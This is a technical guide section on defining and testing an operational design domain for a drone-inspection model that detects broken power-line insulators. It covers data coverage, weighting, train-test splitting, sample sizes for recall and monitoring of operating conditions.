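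*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) lists brightness, contrast, blur, weather and the health of the equipment among the parameters for a camera system. For an inspection drone, equipment health could include a scratched lens or a worn gimbal. In the paper's terminology, an *edge case* has one parameter at its limit, such as the lowest permitted sun. A *corner case* has several at their limits at once, such as the lowest permitted sun with the longest permitted blur. Anything outside the ODD is an *outlier*.

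### Which rules apply to an inspection model

Werner (2026) writes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to define an operational design domain (ODD) that also guides how they select, collect and prepare data. But Werner (2025) points out in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* that EASA has not yet given them a format or method for writing an ODD.

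In late 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency invited comments from both manned and unmanned aviation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to specific parts of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, opened a draft of the matching industry standard, ED-324, for comment in August 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development.

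All of these documents concern aviation products. A landing system must meet much stricter requirements than a defect detector, because its errors can endanger an aircraft, whereas an inspector can check a defect report before anyone acts on it. The aviation rules probably don't cover a model that analyzes insulator photographs after the flight, but they are more likely to apply to a detector that helps steer the drone, like the one in the transmission-tower experiment by Riss and colleagues.

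Some guidance is specific to inspection. For solar plants, the IEC specification described in the section on real flights sets limits on sunlight, wind and resolution, which a team can copy into its ODD. For wind turbines, the assurance company DNV has announced a joint industry project on independently validating the software that processes drone images of blades. DNV's *Wind turbine blade damage detection using artificial intelligence (Blade-AI)* says the project will cover data requirements, test metrics and reporting formats. This work is still planned, so it doesn't yet give operators a test to run.

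### An ODD for insulators

Suppose an electricity company wants a model that finds broken insulators in close-ups from 5 m, with each pixel covering 1 mm. Its ODD might begin like this, with illustrative limits:

| Factor | Range | Where the value for each image comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sun elevation | 5° to 65° | time and position of the flight |
| Visibility | 1 km or more | sensor on site or nearest weather station |
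| Precipitation | none, or rain up to 2 mm per hour | rain gauge or crew's notes |
| Blur length | up to 5 pixels | speed, rotation and exposure time |
| Surface wetness | dry, damp or wet | person who labels the image |
| Background | sky, forest, fields or buildings | person who labels the image |

Translating the visibility limit into image properties helps the team decide which images to collect. At a visibility of 1 km, according to the fog formula given earlier, an insulator 5 m away keeps 98% of its contrast, while a hillside 300 m behind it keeps only 31%. The team therefore needs misty images with distant backgrounds more than it needs images of insulators obscured by mist.

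The team should store the measured value for each image, such as a sun elevation of 12°, and not just a category such as "morning", so that it can redraw the categories later without going back to the flight logs. A weather station 20 km away may miss mist in a valley, so the crew members should at least note the conditions they see on site. Each image's record should also include the site, flight, tower, camera and type of defect.

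These last entries show which conditions always occur together. If every misty image comes from one line with porcelain insulators, and every clear one from lines with glass, nobody can tell whether a drop in recall comes from the mist or the porcelain.

The check should also cover where objects appear in the frame. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) found a position bias in a dataset for detecting drones from the ground. Their ODD required drones to be spread evenly over the image, but 70% were in a small area at the centre. They corrected this by cropping windows at random positions around each drone. An inspection drone that centres every insulator before taking a picture would probably create the same bias.

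### Finding the empty combinations

Some factors depend on each other. Rain falling on a dry insulator, for instance, is hardly possible. The team can therefore merge visibility, precipitation and wetness into five weather states: sunny, overcast, mist, light rain, and wet after rain. With four times of day, three blur levels and four backgrounds, the number of combinations is

4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 240

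A short program can sort every image into one of the 240 combinations and count the flights and different defects in each. Counting only images would mislead, because a single hovering flight can add hundreds of nearly identical frames to one combination. The team then marks the combinations that cannot occur and lists the remaining empty ones.

Collecting images for all 240 combinations may cost too much. A common compromise in software testing is pairwise coverage, in which every value of one factor appears at least once with every value of each other factor. The example has 95 such pairs of values. Covering them takes at least 20 combinations, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of weather and time of day, and each combination contains only one of them. This plan covers all 95 pairs in 20 combinations. Each cell gives the background and the blur level, where low means under 1 pixel, medium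 1 to 3 and high 3 to 5.

| | Morning | Midday | Afternoon | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | sky, low | forest, high | fields, medium | buildings, low |
| Overcast | forest, medium | fields, low | buildings, high | sky, medium |
| Mist | fields, high | buildings, medium | sky, low | forest, high |
| Light rain | buildings, low | sky, high | forest, medium | fields, low |
| Wet after rain | sky, medium | forest, low | fields, high | buildings, medium |

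Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions together. The plan includes light rain at dusk only with low blur, but cameras lengthen their exposure in dim light, which increases motion blur. The combination of dusk, rain and high blur should be added to the list, along with any other corner case that the crews consider likely.

The number of visits matters more than the number of combinations. Covering every combination of weather and time of day takes 20 separate visits, whichever plan the team follows. On each visit, the crew can photograph towers against different backgrounds at 0.5, 2 and 4 m/s, which gives blur lengths of 0.5, 2 and 4 pixels at an exposure of 1/1000 s. If the line passes all four backgrounds, each visit covers 12 combinations, and 20 visits cover all 240. Pairwise coverage saves the most work when every factor is hard to change.

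### Filling the gaps

Planned flights are the best way to fill a gap because real images can be used for both training and testing. The crew can keep a list of missing weather conditions and fly when the forecast matches one. If mist lasts all day, four flights fill a row of the plan.

For training, the team can also look for images on which the current model fails. Cappi and colleagues treat dataset design as a loop in which a team collects more images of airports where results are weak. An inspection team doesn't know which unlabelled images contain a missed defect. Overlapping frames help, because if the model reports a broken insulator in one frame and nothing in the next, at least one answer is wrong. When repair crews find a faulty insulator that the model missed, someone can also find the old images of it and label them.

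This selection leaves out faults that the model misses in every frame, so a person should also label some randomly chosen images. Images chosen because the model failed on them should stay out of the test set. They would make the current model look worse than it is, and could favour a new model only because it fails on different images.

Oversampling means loading images of rare conditions more often during training. It requires no new images and works well with augmentation, but neither method adds new insulators, and a network trained repeatedly on the same 100 misty photographs may memorise them.

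Synthetic images make sense for conditions that a working drone could encounter but that would be unsafe to fly in to collect data, such as a sudden gust beside a live power line. Conditions in which no crew would fly belong outside the operational design domain (ODD) and need no images.

Using more than one generator also helps. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors on different mixtures of their five image sources, and the one trained on all five had the highest average mAP50. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly on the rest. An insulator detector trained on artificial fog from a single program could well have the same problem.

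### Weighting conditions

The weighting from the first section also works for whole conditions. The weight of a condition c is w(c) = q(c) / p(c), its share of the images in use divided by its share of the data, and the software multiplies the training error on each image by it. The company in the example might have these shares:

| Weather | Share of the data, p | Share in use, q | Weight, q / p |
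|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Overcast | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Mist | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Light rain | 8% | 10% | 1.25 |
| Wet after rain | 0% | 10% | undefined |

Large weights make the data less informative, because a few images count for a lot. A rough measure of what remains is the effective number of images:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The sums run over all the images. With 5,000 images in the proportions shown in the table, the effective number is about 3,100. Weighting also has less effect on a large network that already fits all its training images almost perfectly, because the weights multiply errors that are close to zero.

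As with the missing fog in the first section, weighting can't help with wet insulators because the data has none. Weighting the test results has the same limit. Suppose the model finds 90% of the defects in the other four weather states, and 10% of all defects in use are on wet insulators. Overall recall could then be anywhere from 81%, if the model misses every defect on wet insulators, to 91%, if it finds them all. Reporting 90% assumes that the model handles wet insulators as well as the rest, which nobody has checked.

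### Splitting by site and flight

Splitting the images at random nearly always puts images of the same defect in both the training and test sets. With the overlap used in Li and colleagues' bridge survey, each point appears in about seven images. If a random split puts 20% of the images in the test set, and one image of a defect is among them, the chance that the other six are too is 0.2⁶, or less than one in 10,000. Almost every test image would therefore have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the score would partly reflect memorization.

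Belcaid and colleagues similarly point out that several images of one intruding drone in their surveillance data represent a single intrusion and are not independent. But they split their dataset after enlarging it with crops and mosaics, which risks the leak that *RMR-P* avoids by splitting first.

How to split the images between training and test depends on how the company will use the model. If the model will inspect new lines, each site should go entirely to training or entirely to test. *LARD 2.0* does this with airports, placing about half in each set so that no runway in the test has appeared in training. If the model will inspect the same towers every year, both sets can include those towers, as long as the training and test images come from flights on different days, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how the model will perform on a new line.

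If the images are split by site, each weather state needs at least two sites, and preferably more. If all the misty flights took place at one site, mist can appear in training or in the test but not in both. A third group of sites, the validation set, is useful for choosing the confidence threshold and the image size. Choosing them on the test images would raise the score, as may have happened in the bridge study by Bartczak and colleagues.

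The team should also set aside real test images for every condition, including conditions for which it uses synthetic training images. In the HazyDet experiment, training on artificial haze improved scores more than four times as much on artificial test images as on real ones. Corruption suites are still useful for finding the blur length at which a model starts to fail, but the team should report their scores in a separate table.

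### How many defects each condition needs

A recall measured on a few defects can be far from the true value. To estimate a recall R to within a margin m at 95% confidence, a test needs roughly

n = 1.96² × R × (1 − R) / m²

independent defects. For a recall of 0.90 and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138.3, so the test needs 139. Other targets need these numbers:

| Expected recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
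|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35 | 139 | 385 |
| 0.80 | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 0.50 | 97 | 385 | 1,068 |

A condition in which the model does badly needs a larger test, since the required number peaks at a recall of 0.50.

Testing all 240 combinations this precisely would take more than 33,000 defects. Testing each weather state, time of day, blur level and background separately takes far fewer, because every defect counts towards all four factors. If 695 defects are spread evenly, each weather state has 139, each time of day and each background has about 174, and each blur level has about 232.

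Even 139 broken insulators may be hard to find. If 1% of insulators are broken, a crew would have to photograph about 13,900 insulators in mist to get that many. But electricity companies already replace broken insulators, so they could keep the old ones, mount them on a test mast and photograph the same 139 in all five weather states. Using the same insulators also makes the comparison between weather states more precise, for the same reason that paired frames do in rendered weather. The mast would need to stand in front of more than one background, and none of its insulators could appear in the training images.

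The formula assumes that one miss says nothing about the next. Defects on the same tower share light, background and camera angle, so misses tend to come in groups. If each tower has k defects and the correlation between their results is r, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × r

With five defects per tower and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, which raises 139 to about 250. Several photographs of the same defect count as one defect.

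### Reporting each condition and the worst one

The results table should have a row for each condition, listing the number of sites, flights and defects, the recall, and the recall's 95% confidence interval. With the interval, readers are less likely to trust a score that is high by chance. Wilson's method suits small samples and high scores. By this method, a model that finds 11 of 12 defects in mist has a recall of 0.92 with an interval from 0.65 to 0.99. If it finds 125 of 139, the interval is 0.84 to 0.94.

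Test results should include both the overall recall, weighted by the condition shares from the first section, and the worst recall in any condition. The worst figure tends to slightly understate the model's true recall in that condition, because the lowest of several noisy scores has usually been lowered by chance. If a model had a true recall of 0.90 in all five weather states, and each test used 139 defects, the lowest of the five scores would average about 0.87. Retesting the worst condition on new defects would show how much of the gap between overall and worst recall is real.

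The results table should include a false alarm rate for each condition, measured as the share of sound insulators that the model reports as broken. This rate carries over from the test set to the line much better than precision, which depends on the share of insulators that are broken. Suppose the model finds 90% of broken insulators and wrongly reports 2% of sound ones. In a test with 500 broken and 500 sound insulators, it makes 450 correct reports and 10 false ones, a precision of 98%. On a line where 10 in 1,000 are broken, it makes 9 correct reports and about 20 false ones, a precision of 31%.

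The company should set its pass mark before seeing the results. It might require the lower end of the interval to stay above 0.80 in every condition. If the model fails only in light rain, the company can collect more rainy images or take rain out of the ODD.

### Monitoring conditions in use

In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA includes performance monitoring in the evidence that a system works within its declared domain. For an inspection model, the simplest monitor compares each image's record with the ODD. If the image falls outside it, for example because the sun is at 3° or the blur is 9 pixels long, the software sends the image to a person or asks the crew to fly again.

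A list of separate limits can still let through a combination that nobody has tested. The company may have flown in low sun over dry insulators and in high sun over wet ones, but never in low sun over wet ones. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, address this by building the boundary of the ODD from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition i gives a new condition x an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The total affinity is

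α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded flights give affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 and all the others are too different to matter, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. The monitor accepts the condition if the total reaches a threshold. The team uses held-back recorded conditions to set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejects no more than a chosen share of similar future conditions.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD they already knew. With the chosen share at 10%, more than 99% of the conditions the monitor accepted were inside the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for one part and 46% for the other, because the recorded data did not cover large areas of the ODD. An inspection company with a few dozen flights can expect many unnecessary warnings at first. Each warning also identifies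 a condition worth adding to the dataset.

In a separate comparison, the team removed one region from the ODD and measured how often each method accepted points from it. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the recorded points, accepted 55% of those points. The affinity method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once the team gave it examples of what to exclude.

The method draws its boundary around the conditions in the recorded data, whether or not the model works in them. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a dangerous condition stays inside the boundary if it appears in the records. An inspection team could build the boundary only from conditions in which the model has passed its test.

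A monitor of this kind cannot react to a factor that nobody recorded. Kaakai and colleagues use the term *novelty* for data that lies inside the ODD by every listed parameter but would lie outside it if the list were complete. An image of a frosted insulator is an example if the company records only sun, visibility, rain and blur. They warn that monitoring may not detect novelty during operation, so the best defence is to choose the parameters carefully during development.

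Regular checks by people can reveal some of the conditions missing from the list. Each month, an inspector could look at 300 randomly chosen insulators that the model passed as sound. If none is broken, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the insulators passed are broken. If the inspector finds a broken one, the team can look for what sets its images apart and add that factor to the ODD. The monthly records also show whether the mix of conditions is changing. If the share of misty images rises from 10% to 30%, the company needs to recalculate the model's overall recall, even though the model hasn't changed.
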